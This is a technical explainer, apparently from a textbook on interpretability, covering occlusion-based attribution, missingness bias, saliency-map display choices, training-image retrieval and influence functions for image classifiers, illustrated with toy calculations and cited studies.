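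Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit badly, and propose showing users how good the fit is. They also note that, however good the fit, no set of visible or hidden segments can express why a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". How the segments are drawn also matters, because everything inside one segment gets the same number. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) therefore compares several ways of drawing them for scanned documents.

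### Shapley values over regions

The sliding square measures what a region adds when everything else is already visible. The Shapley value averages what it adds over every order of revealing the regions. For n regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C and i) − f(C) ]

where C runs over all sets of regions that leave out i, and f(C) is the score with only C visible. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in C come before i.

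The two ears can appear in only two orders. If the left ear appears first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the right ear adds nothing. In the other order, the contributions are reversed. Each ear therefore gets ½ on average, the same as with integrated gradients.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together. The values satisfy completeness, with the fully hidden image as the baseline. Interchangeable regions get equal values, and a region that never affects the model's output gets zero. The values for a weighted combination of models are the same weighted combination of each model's values.

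Calculating exact Shapley values for n regions takes 2ⁿ runs of the classifier, one for each combination of hidden and visible regions. Twenty regions need about a million runs, and LIME's 50 segments would need about 10¹⁵. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of the combinations. For example, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided photographs into about 250 segments and estimated their values from 5,000 samples.

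Teneggi and colleagues avoid sampling by dividing the image into quadrants. Four regions need only 16 runs. The method then divides each quadrant with a positive value into four again and ignores the others. Reaching one relevant block of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 256 by 256 takes three divisions, or at most 48 runs. The values are exact if a single part of the image is enough for the label, as one infected cell is enough to call a blood sample infected. The two-ear classifier meets this condition, but the bicycle model doesn't. If the bicycle's wheels lie in different quadrants, the first division gives both quadrants positive values, but the search stops there because neither quadrant scores anything by itself.

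*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says that Shapley values account for how a region's importance depends on which other regions are present, but notes objections to reading the values as causes when features depend on one another. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that some of the properties that define Shapley values suit images poorly. The toy models show a simpler limitation. Each wheel gets ½ and so does each ear, so the values don't show whether the model needs both regions or either one is enough.

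### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over many masks, one can look for a single mask that has a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest area whose removal makes the score collapse. Their mask m has a value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched) at each pixel, and the search minimises

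λ Σ (1 − m) + f(x blurred according to m)

The first term penalises hiding too much, and the second is the score that remains. The search can also be reversed to find the smallest area that keeps the score high by itself. In the two-ear classifier, the best mask for removing the score hides both ears. The best mask for keeping the score shows only one ear, and which one is arbitrary.

Unlike the other methods here, the search needs gradients. It takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. For the two-ear classifier, the gradient is zero at the full photograph, so a search that started there would make no progress. Fong and Vedaldi instead start with a circular mask that already lowers the score by 99%.

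An unrestricted search also finds masks that fool the network. One mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky instead of hiding the pole the network had recognised. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse, smooth mask and shift it randomly by a few pixels at each step. With these restrictions, the mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" marked a spoon. When they hid the spoon and the jar of sauce separately by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more.

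The result still depends on λ, which weights area against score and has no natural value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this choice by fixing the area. For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, it searches for the smooth mask that keeps the score highest, then reports the smallest area that reaches a target such as the original score. With 1,600 steps per area, this takes 9,600 forward and backward passes. On a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole photograph. The rest may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur itself may have raised the score.

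| Method | Two ears (either is enough) | Two wheels (both needed) | Runs per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, covering one part at a time | 0 each | 1 each | 442 |
| RISE | 1 each, background ¾ | ½ each, background ¼ | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| LIME, all copies counting equally | ½ each | ½ each | 1,000 |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each | 2ⁿ, or a sample |
| Mask search, removing the score | hides both ears | hides one wheel | 300, with gradients |
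| Mask search, keeping the score | shows one ear | shows both wheels | 300 or 9,600, with gradients |

LIME, Shapley values and the contrast in RISE each give the same result for two opposite rules. The sliding square and the mask searches give different results for the two rules. If a region has a high Shapley value but hiding it alone has no effect, there is good reason to look for a substitute elsewhere in the image.

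### What hiding gains over gradients

All of these methods use the classifier's actual scores, including for large changes whose effects a gradient can't predict. Anyone with access to the model can easily check the results by hiding the same region in the same way and looking at the score. Except for the mask searches, the methods don't need weights or gradients, so they work on models available only through a web service. They also don't depend on the network's design. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to explain individual words in captions that a model wrote for photographs.

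The classifier must still be given a full grid of numbers when part of an image is hidden, so the hidden pixels have to be replaced with other values. Those values also affect the score, so a fall in the score may not come from the loss of what was hidden.

### The choice of filling

Even in the four-pixel classifier, the effect of hiding a pixel depends on what replaces it. The second pixel has the value 231 and a weight of −0.5 for "cat". Filling it with black (0) raises the cat score by 115.5, filling it with mid-grey (128) raises it by 51.5, and filling it with white (255) lowers it by 12. The pixel therefore counts against "cat" if black or grey represents a missing pixel, but in favour of it if white does. All three results are correct, because each compares the pixel with a different alternative.

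Filling in the hidden parts can also give a deep network an image unlike any in its training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and had a ResNet-50 classify them. The network labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed. Over many photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image covered, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares, an effect Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

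This also affects the explanations. They ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight filling colours, including black, white and red, and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed only slightly more than random ones would. Removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed the prediction about as quickly as removing patches in random order. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search did no better in this test. The test itself blacks out patches, so it shows only that the black squares hide any difference from a random ranking, not that these explanations are wrong.

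The same bias can affect medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labelled "tumor". After they blacked out irrelevant parts, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An explanation based on such tests would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

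Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when the filling was the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise. Blurring reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise a fully blurred photograph, so a classifier may too. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven fillings and found that, across all of them, the more information a filling removed, the less the result resembled the model's training images. Most of the fillings weren't neutral by themselves, since the model often still predicted some class with confidence when one of them covered the whole image.

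Picard and colleagues therefore compute a filling for each model by searching for a natural-looking image that produces no activity in the layer just before the class scores. This gave a better trade-off than the fillings they had tested. The image differed greatly from model to model, so human judgment is a poor guide to which images are empty for a network. However, the method needs access to the model's internals, so it loses one of the advantages of hiding.

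### Filling the hole with generated content

A generative model can fill the hidden area with plausible content. In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen used such content instead of grey in the sliding-square method and LIME. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for the approach in fields where altered images have to look realistic, and cites medical studies that replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

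A realistic filling may put back what the method was trying to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the method hides the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the score hardly changes and the snow looks unimportant. When the method hides the dog, the generator may put snow there as well, which adds evidence for "husky". The explanation therefore fails for a model that relies on the background, a flaw that engineers would want to catch.

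Telling the generator what to paint avoids some of this. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to fill the hole with the classifier's second-choice class. A change of label then shows which regions separate the first choice from the second, a narrower question than what the first choice depends on. The test leaves out some classes that differ only in fine details, because Stable Diffusion can't draw them. It also hides at most 50% of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often adds another object of the second class.

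### Leaving patches out altogether

Vision transformers don't always need a filling for the hidden parts of an image. A transformer attaches a position to each patch and then handles the patches as a set. Attention works on a set of any size, so Jain and colleagues deleted the hidden patches after the positions were attached. This doesn't work for a convolutional network, which needs a complete image.

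A small transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when patches covering large parts of the image were deleted, and when the label did change, the new label was usually related to the original. Fill colours no longer mattered, and LIME's ranking clearly beat a random one. Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. Retraining changed the ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal and the transformer's very little, which suggests that missing patches had not seriously disturbed the transformer before retraining.

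Poolpol and colleagues found that the way they hid image patches affected the confidence of their breast MRI transformer. They hid patches in random order and averaged the model's confidence over all stages, from nothing hidden to everything hidden. The average was 0.36 when they filled the patches with black and 0.51 when they blocked attention to them instead. The same patches were hidden both times, so the difference comes from the black filling.

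Deletion removes only whole patches, so hiding an irregular segment also removes everything else in the patches it touches. It doesn't allow partly hidden patches either, which rules out Fong and Vedaldi's search. Transformers that merge neighbouring patches between stages probably need a complete grid, as convolutional networks do, which deletion would break up.

For other networks, retraining on masked images reduces the bias, but it produces a new model whose explanations may not apply to the old one. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs with a linear formula, fitted to predict the model's label for the full image from its class scores for a masked version. For ten classes, the formula has only 110 parameters. In their tests on medical data, this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the transformer's attention did, and on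 brain scans it improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full images. This measure also counts legitimate changes, since a scan with its tumour covered should look healthier. They partly address this by showing that the drift towards "healthy" persisted when they left the centre of the scan, where tumours are most likely, uncovered. The correction has a similar problem because it is fitted with "tumor" as the target even for scans whose tumour is hidden. It may therefore remove some real effects of hiding parts of the image along with the bias, and the resulting explanation describes the model and the correction together.

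## What changes when a saliency map is drawn as an outline or a masked image?

Saliency methods based on gradients, attention weights or hiding squares of the image all produce a grid of numbers. The choice of how to draw that grid affects which parts of the evidence a viewer sees.

### One grid, several pictures

The grid below is an invented saliency map for "cat" on a 20-cell image. The high values at the top left and top right cover the cat's ears. The two negative values cover a dog collar, which counts against "cat".

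| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **2** | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | −5 | −6 | 0 | 2 |

A heatmap colours every cell according to its value. A masked image shows only the cells at or above a threshold and blacks out the rest, and an outline traces the edge of those same cells. A threshold of 6 keeps three cells, all on the left ear. A threshold of 4 keeps seven cells in two separate regions, one on each ear. Someone who saw only one of these pictures would think the model had used one ear or both, depending on the threshold.

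The ranking within the region is lost, so the 9 and the 4 on the left ear look equally important. Weak evidence outside the region looks the same as no evidence. The positive values add up to 46, and the higher threshold removes 25 of that, including the whole right ear. The collar disappears at both thresholds, so neither picture shows that anything counted against "cat".

There is no natural choice of threshold. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, and mentions another rule, one standard deviation above the mean. If negative values are first set to zero, as in Grad-CAM, the two rules give thresholds of 4.5 and about 4.9 on this grid. Both select the 9, the two 6s and the 5, which is yet another region. Neither rule depends on how much of the image the model needs.

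Some drawings preserve more of the ranking. The contour maps of Zhao and colleagues have five lines at equally spaced values, coloured by level. A masked image can also show degrees of importance. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, masks the photograph with the importance values, so that pixels with higher values show through more strongly. But the result also depends on the photograph's own brightness, so a pale pixel at half strength can look the same as a darker pixel at full strength.

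### Clipping and tracing

Real saliency maps have a much wider range of values than this grid, so even a heatmap can hide most of the evidence. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) drew an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a fireboat, making each pixel's brightness proportional to its value. Only about 500 pixels were visible, and they held 7.7% of the total importance. Across 63 images and three saliency methods, showing 80% of the total importance would have taken about 150,000 of the million pixels.

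Their remedy is to clip the map, lowering all values above a chosen percentile to the value at that percentile. If the fireboat map's pixels are added up from strongest to weakest until they reach 75% of the total, some of the pixels included have only 1/25 of the highest value. On a brightness scale that ends at 255, such a pixel gets about 10 and looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the highest value to only five times that pixel's value, so the pixel gets about 50 and becomes visible. However, the top 1% of pixels then all look the same.

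"Clipping" can mean something else in other software. Google Cloud describes an upper setting that excludes values above a chosen percentile from the highlighted areas instead of lowering them. Its integrated gradients example sets the lower limit at the 70th percentile and the upper limit at the 99.9th, which, taken literally, removes the strongest 0.1% of pixels from the picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues draw outlines by filling small holes in the map, removing isolated specks and grouping touching pixels into regions. They then rank the regions by total importance, keep the top few and trace their borders. On the small grid with a threshold of 4, the left ear totals 25 and the right ear 13, so keeping only the top region would remove the right ear. Removing specks is also risky if the model relies on a fine, noise-like texture, as they acknowledge.

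An outline has the advantage of leaving the photograph inside it visible. Five ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and then compared the displays, with two of the five judging each image. On 87 images, they preferred the unclipped heatmap to the clipped one by about two to one. The clipped version more often highlighted features they considered irrelevant, while the unclipped one more often missed important features. On another 51 images, they preferred outlines to clipped heatmaps, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 judgments against the outline, the doctor said the outline had missed something important.

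These are preferences, and the experiment did not measure whether any display made the diagnoses more accurate.

### How XRAI ranks regions

XRAI, one of the two methods behind Google's image overlays, ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, describe the following procedure:

1. Run integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with brightness x is x away from black and 1 − x away from white, so the two distances always add up to 1. A black pixel, which gets nothing from the black baseline, can now get credit from the white one.
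2. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour. Do this six times, from fine to coarse, ignore segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels so that they include their own edges. The classifier plays no part in this step.
3. Find the segment with the highest average importance per pixel and add it to the selection.
4. Recalculate the averages, counting only pixels not yet selected, and repeat until the selection covers the image or no segments remain.

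The order of selection is the ranking, which software can draw as a heatmap or cut off at, say, the top 10% of the image's area.

Suppose the edges in the photograph divide the small grid into the left ear (cells A1 to B2), the right ear (D1 to E2), the collar and the background. These segments average 6.25, 4, −5.5 and 0.5, so XRAI selects the left ear first, then the right ear, the background and the collar. The 3 on the right ear, which both thresholds removed, now appears with the rest of its segment. The 9 and the 4 on the left ear get the same rank.

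Averaging saliency values over a region helps when the values of single pixels are unreliable. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found positive and negative values for "cat" scattered over both animals. The values added up to a positive number over the cat and a negative number over the dog, so the totals distinguished the two animals better than the single-pixel values did.

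XRAI takes the shape of each region from the photograph. It would produce the same segments for any classifier, even an untrained one, and only their ranking depends on the model. If a model recognised dogs by the nose alone, and the nose and muzzle formed one segment, XRAI would neatly outline the whole muzzle. A neat outline is therefore not evidence that the model uses the shape it encloses.

Kapishnikov and colleagues started with blurred photographs, sharpened the highest-ranked parts first and measured how quickly the model's original prediction recovered. XRAI scored higher than Grad-CAM on an Inception network (0.720 to 0.703, where higher is better) but lower on a ResNet-50 (0.749 to 0.760). Integrated gradients from a black baseline scored only about 0.52 on both, so working with regions helped a great deal. XRAI had a much clearer lead over Grad-CAM, 0.836 to 0.742, in a test of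 how well the maps matched the objects' actual shapes, but segments that follow the edges of objects have an advantage in that test whatever the model relies on.

People can also misread what a highlighted region means. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain a model that predicts whether people will see part of a phone screen as tappable. XRAI can highlight text beside a button because the button wouldn't look tappable without it, even though the text itself isn't tappable. The paper reports that the heatmaps take practice to use well and that XRAI values can't be compared between images, so the brightest region in one picture may matter less than a dim region in another.

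### A masked image as a claim

Anyone who offers a masked image as an explanation is claiming that the visible part is enough for the classifier to make its prediction. Running the classifier on the masked image tests that claim. Thresholding a saliency map doesn't include this test, but Fong and Vedaldi's mask searches do.

In the two-ear classifier, either ear alone is enough for the model to output "cat", so if the ears are the same size, there are two smallest sufficient regions. A viewer who sees only the left ear may expect the model to fail without it, but the model would still output "cat" because the right ear remains.

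Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, try to control how often the claim holds. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate. It needs a saliency map for each of a set of calibration images:

1. For each calibration image i, find the highest threshold σᵢ at which the visible pixels alone give the same label as the full image.
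2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, such as 5%. From the k values of σᵢ, take the largest σ for which (number of images with σᵢ ≥ σ, plus 1) / (k + 1) is at least 1 − ε.
3. For a new image, show every pixel whose importance is at least σ.

With 19 calibration images and a 5% error rate, step 2 selects the second-lowest threshold, because 18 of the 19 images have a threshold at least that high and (18 + 1)/20 is 95%. Other versions of the method show whole segments instead of scattered pixels, and one also puts all the saliency maps on a common scale.

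Alkhatib and Lowry tested the method on ResNet-50 classifiers for six sets of images. FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, gave the most compact results. With whole segments, rescaled maps and a 5% error rate, the visible region averaged 34% of the image on Imagenette, a set of ten ordinary classes, and 90% on a set of 102 kinds of flower. Allowing more errors makes the region smaller, and at a 15% error rate the Imagenette average fell to 20%. Maps from KernelSHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values, needed about 93% of the image or more on every set, so the masked images satisfied the claim but hid too little to explain much.

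The actual error rates were often higher than the chosen one. In the same FastSHAP tests, the visible region kept the label for 91 to 97% of images and fell short of 95% on four of the six sets. One method, GradientSHAP, did much worse when the display showed single pixels from photographs of dogs and cats. On average, 88% of the image was visible, but the label stayed the same in only 79% of cases.

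A likely reason is that the guarantee assumes larger regions work at least as well as smaller ones. Step 1 records the highest threshold that works, but a lower threshold, which keeps more pixels, can still fail. The extra pixels may be evidence against the class, or the pattern of remaining holes may affect the network's prediction, as it did in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

Whether the visible region is sufficient for the classifier's prediction also depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Alkhatib and Lowry describe their regions as sufficient whatever the hidden parts contain, but their tests replaced those parts with a single fixed value, close to the average colour of the training images. The error rate is also an average over many images, so it doesn't show whether the region is sufficient in the image a user is looking at. Running the classifier once on the masked version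 of that image would show this.

### Heatmaps, contours and masks compared

Zhao and colleagues tested how the way a saliency map is drawn affects people's judgment of it. They made Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 and chose imperfect ones. A third covered the object and much else, a third covered only part of the object, and a third partly overlapped it. Each of the 90 participants saw only heatmaps, only contours or only masks, for 60 trials. Each trial showed nine versions of one map, drawn with different settings, beside a photograph with the object outlined. Participants selected every version that they thought captured the object well.

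The researchers measured the actual match between the object and the highlighted region as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, which ranges from 0 to 1. Participants accepted more versions as this overlap rose, but the rate depended on the display.

| Display | Extra versions accepted per unit of overlap | Versions accepted (of nine) when the map covered too much |
|---|---|---|
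| Heatmap | 7.96 | 3.90 |
| Contours | 8.53 | 4.24 |
| Mask | 4.36 | 2.63 |

An increase of 0.1 in the overlap therefore led people to accept about 0.8 more heatmaps, 0.9 more contour maps and 0.4 more masks. The difference between heatmaps and contour maps was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues think viewers of heatmaps and contour maps used the extra detail to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask shows as strongly as the rest. This seems right, but each mask may also have had fewer acceptable versions among its nine, because moving the threshold adds or removes whole areas.

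Across all three displays, people accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.59 on average) than of maps that covered too little (2.41). They rated contours as more mentally demanding than heatmaps on a standard workload questionnaire, with averages of 5.6 and 4.97, though the margins of error (0.47 on each) overlap.

The experiment measured whether a map seemed to match an object, not whether people understood the model. People tolerated maps that covered too much, which could hide a fault in the model. If the model relies on the grass around a dog, for example, people may still accept a bright area that includes both the dog and the grass as a good explanation of "dog".

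### Naming the object from the visible parts

Another way to test masked images is to ask people what they show. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, started with almost black images and revealed the most important pixels first, in 15 steps over one minute. Participants typed the name of the object as soon as they recognised it. The 76 registered participants completed 3,836 rounds with 102 photographs from 17 classes.

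The order came from LRP, a sliding black square, ProtoPNet (which compares parts of an image with learned examples) or maps on which people had marked the most informative parts.

| Source of the order | Rounds with the object recognised | Average number of pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Sliding square | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet's lead is hard to interpret because it revealed more of each image. The maps also differed from one another. LRP's maps correlated only weakly with the human maps, and those from the sliding square and ProtoPNet often didn't correlate with them at all. People can evidently recognise an object from quite different parts of it, so a person's success doesn't show that the model used the same parts. If a model recognises huskies by snow, a faithful mask would do badly in this test because few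 people shown snow would type "husky". Dawoud and colleagues note that their displays left out negative evidence, and that showing only the top 10 to 15% of the image may hide signs that a model relies on a false cue.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) deals with unequal areas by ensuring that no competing method reveals more of the image than its own. Participants saw a heatmap beside the matching masked image and answered "What is this object?" The study compares saliency methods, but it can't show which display helped because both appeared together.

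*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compared displays using faces that a classifier had sorted into six expressions. Each picture appeared for a fraction of a second, as little as 33 milliseconds, and 176 people then named the expression. A Grad-CAM map without the photograph helped least. A masked photograph helped more because it showed parts of the actual face. At the shortest exposure, an outline drawing and the paper's own computer-generated sketches both helped more than the full photograph.

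However, software drew that outline by tracing the eyes, mouth and other features from standard facial landmarks. Unlike the outlines described above, this outline was not based on a saliency map, so it would look the same for any classifier. The timed test also left out the most common display, a heatmap laid over the photograph, and participants named the expression the picture conveyed rather than working out why the classifier chose it.

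In a second study, Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten people without medical training as they judged photographs of skin lesions. One participant found the edge of a saliency map too blurred to show the lesion's true border. The same person said the uneven grey of a masked photograph made the lesion's colour look varied. Varied colour is a warning sign of melanoma, but here the mask had caused it.

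## Why are these training images shown, and did they cause the prediction?

Software that retrieves similar training images only measures distances between embeddings. A short distance is some evidence that the classifier treats the pictures alike, but very little evidence that the training images helped to produce the prediction. A row of these images therefore gives little support for the conclusion it suggests, that the classifier chose this label because it had learned from pictures like these.

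### How the retrieval works

Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network, often the last one before the class scores.
2. Run every training image through the network and store its embedding at that layer.
3. Compute the new image's embedding and its distance to each stored one.
4. Show the closest few images, either from all classes or only from the predicted class.

Every step involves a choice that can change which images appear. Google Cloud suggests trying several layers and keeping one whose neighbours match in class or look sensible. This favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model confuses birds with planes, a layer with odd-looking neighbours may be more informative.

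Searching all classes is useful because it can return neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction, which a search limited to the predicted class cannot do. In a medical example from Google Cloud, a model predicts that a patient has flu. If the nearest stored patients all had flu, the doctor can be more confident, but if some had colds instead, the case needs a closer look.

A small example shows how much the measure of similarity matters. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the classifier uses only the first as its "cat" score, answering "cat" if the score is above 0.3. The test image is at (0.5, 0.9). Training image A, a dog, is at (0.1, 0.9). Training images B and C, both cats, are at (0.5, 0.2) and (3, 0).

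| Measure | A | B | C | Image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.66 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.49 | A |
| Dot product | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.50 | C |
| Distance, cats only | – | 0.70 | 2.66 | B |
| Distance after multiplying by the weights | 0.40 | 0 | 2.50 | B |

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so it favours embeddings with large values. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, which leaves only their directions. (For both of these, higher means more similar.)

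A is the nearest image by ordinary distance because it has the same second coordinate as the test image. But the classifier doesn't use that coordinate. It gives A a score of 0.1, and it gives B the same score as the test image, 0.5. Limiting the search to cats returns B, but only because of the labels. If A had been labeled a cat, it would have come first again.

The last row of the table corrects the mismatch by multiplying each coordinate by its weight in the predicted class's score, here 1 and 0. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes an existing retrieval method, COLE-HP, that uses this product. The multiplication works for the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates. In earlier layers, no single weight measures how much a coordinate matters.

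For classifiers of handwritten Kannada digits, Ford and Keane choose training images that resemble a typical image of the class, rather than those closest to the test image. They build a typical image of each class from the median value of every pixel. They then use LIME and a related method to find the areas that matter for the class, and show the three training images that differ least from the typical one in those areas. These images were farther from the test image than those chosen by COLE-HP (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the typical image (4.14 against 5.55).

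This makes it easier to notice that a misread digit doesn't look like the class the model assigned to it. However, the ranking formula doesn't include the test image, which affects the result only through the predicted class and the pool of candidates. The three images therefore show more about what the class usually looks like than about this prediction.

### Leaving an image out

Even image B, which the classifier scores the same as the test image, need not have affected the prediction. Perhaps the network already classified B correctly early in training and barely changed its weights in response. The direct way to find out is to train the network again without B. If θ stands for the original weights and θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training without image i, the influence of image i is

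ℓ(test; θ₋ᵢ) − ℓ(test; θ)

where ℓ is the loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. A positive result means that the prediction would have been worse without image i.

This procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, is far too slow for most purposes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so measuring the influence of each one would take 50,000 extra training runs. The results are also noisy, because two runs on the same data produce different weights if they start from different random numbers.

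Leave-one-out retraining can also miss causes. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, removing either one may not change the prediction because the other remains. The same problem arose when a grey square covered the toy cat's ears one at a time.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the reasoning. Training has found weights θ at which the average loss over N images is lowest, so its gradient there is zero. Taking image i out removes 1/N of its loss from the average, and the lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the loss, which a large table of second derivatives H, the Hessian, describes. To a first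 approximation,

θ₋ᵢ − θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

where ∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on image i with respect to the weights. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test image's loss gives the estimated influence:

(1/N) ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

We can check the formula by hand on a model with a single weight, θ. Let θ be the average of the training values 0, 0 and 6, so θ = 2, and let the loss be (θ − value)²/2. The curvature is then 1, and the gradient for the third value is 2 − 6 = −4. The formula predicts that without this value θ would fall by 4/3 to about 0.67, but it would actually fall to 0. The estimate is wrong because the formula treats removing a third of the data as a small change. With 1,000 values, the estimated change would be only 0.1% too small.

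For a network with 10 million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so software can only approximate it. The simplest approximation is to leave it out. One training step on image i moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(zᵢ), where η is the step size, and so lowers the test image's loss by about η∇ℓ(test)·∇ℓ(zᵢ). TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these reductions over several copies of the weights saved during training:

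Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(test; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ)

An image scores highly if training on it pushed the weights in a direction that also helped with the test image.

TRAK, from 2023, keeps some information about curvature but first compresses every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection. If g is the compressed gradient for the test image and gᵢ the one for training image i, the score from one network is

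gᵀ (Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of image i. (These are gradients of the log-odds of the correct label, not of the loss.) The last factor gives little credit to images the network already classifies with confidence. TRAK then averages its results over several trained networks.

### Checking the estimates

Researchers usually test such estimates on groups of images, since the effect of removing a single one is tiny. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the standard check, the linear datamodeling score:

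1. Remove a random 1% of the training images, retrain the network and record the loss on a test image.
2. Predict that loss by adding up the estimated influences of the removed images.
3. Repeat this for many random groups, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

A score of 1 means the estimates rank the groups correctly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Step 2 assumes that influences add up, but *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this is true of the approximation, not of actual retraining.

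*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the actual effects of removing one training example and retraining. The first tests used measurements of iris flowers and networks small enough for H to be computed exactly. In a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, but 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Because these estimates used the exact H, the approximations needed for larger networks can't be the only source of error.

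Basu and colleagues tested deeper networks and larger sets of photographs, and concluded that the estimates for deep networks are often wrong. How accurate the estimates were also varied a lot between test images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, even actual retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable answer to compare the estimates with.

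Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They traced the mismatch to five sources, and the three largest are differences in what the two procedures measure:

- Retraining starts from random weights and may end up with a quite different solution, while influence functions describe a small move away from the existing weights.
- Software adds a constant to H so that it can invert it, which has the same effect as penalising any move away from the current weights.
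- Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining that continues from the current weights therefore partly measures the effect of training for longer.

The other two sources are real errors. One comes from treating the loss as a simple curve, and the other from solving the equations approximately. In most networks, they were at least ten times smaller.

What influence functions do approximate is the set of weights that minimises a different objective. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes it out for groups of images, and for the removal of a single image i it becomes

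(1/N) Σᵥ D(θ, v) − (1/N) ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the original weights, D(θ, v) measures how far the network's output for training image v has moved from the original, and λ sets the penalty for changing the weights. The solution is a network with similar weights that does worse on image i but otherwise behaves much as before. In tests by Bae and colleagues, influence functions closely matched this quantity, even where they failed to predict the result of retraining.

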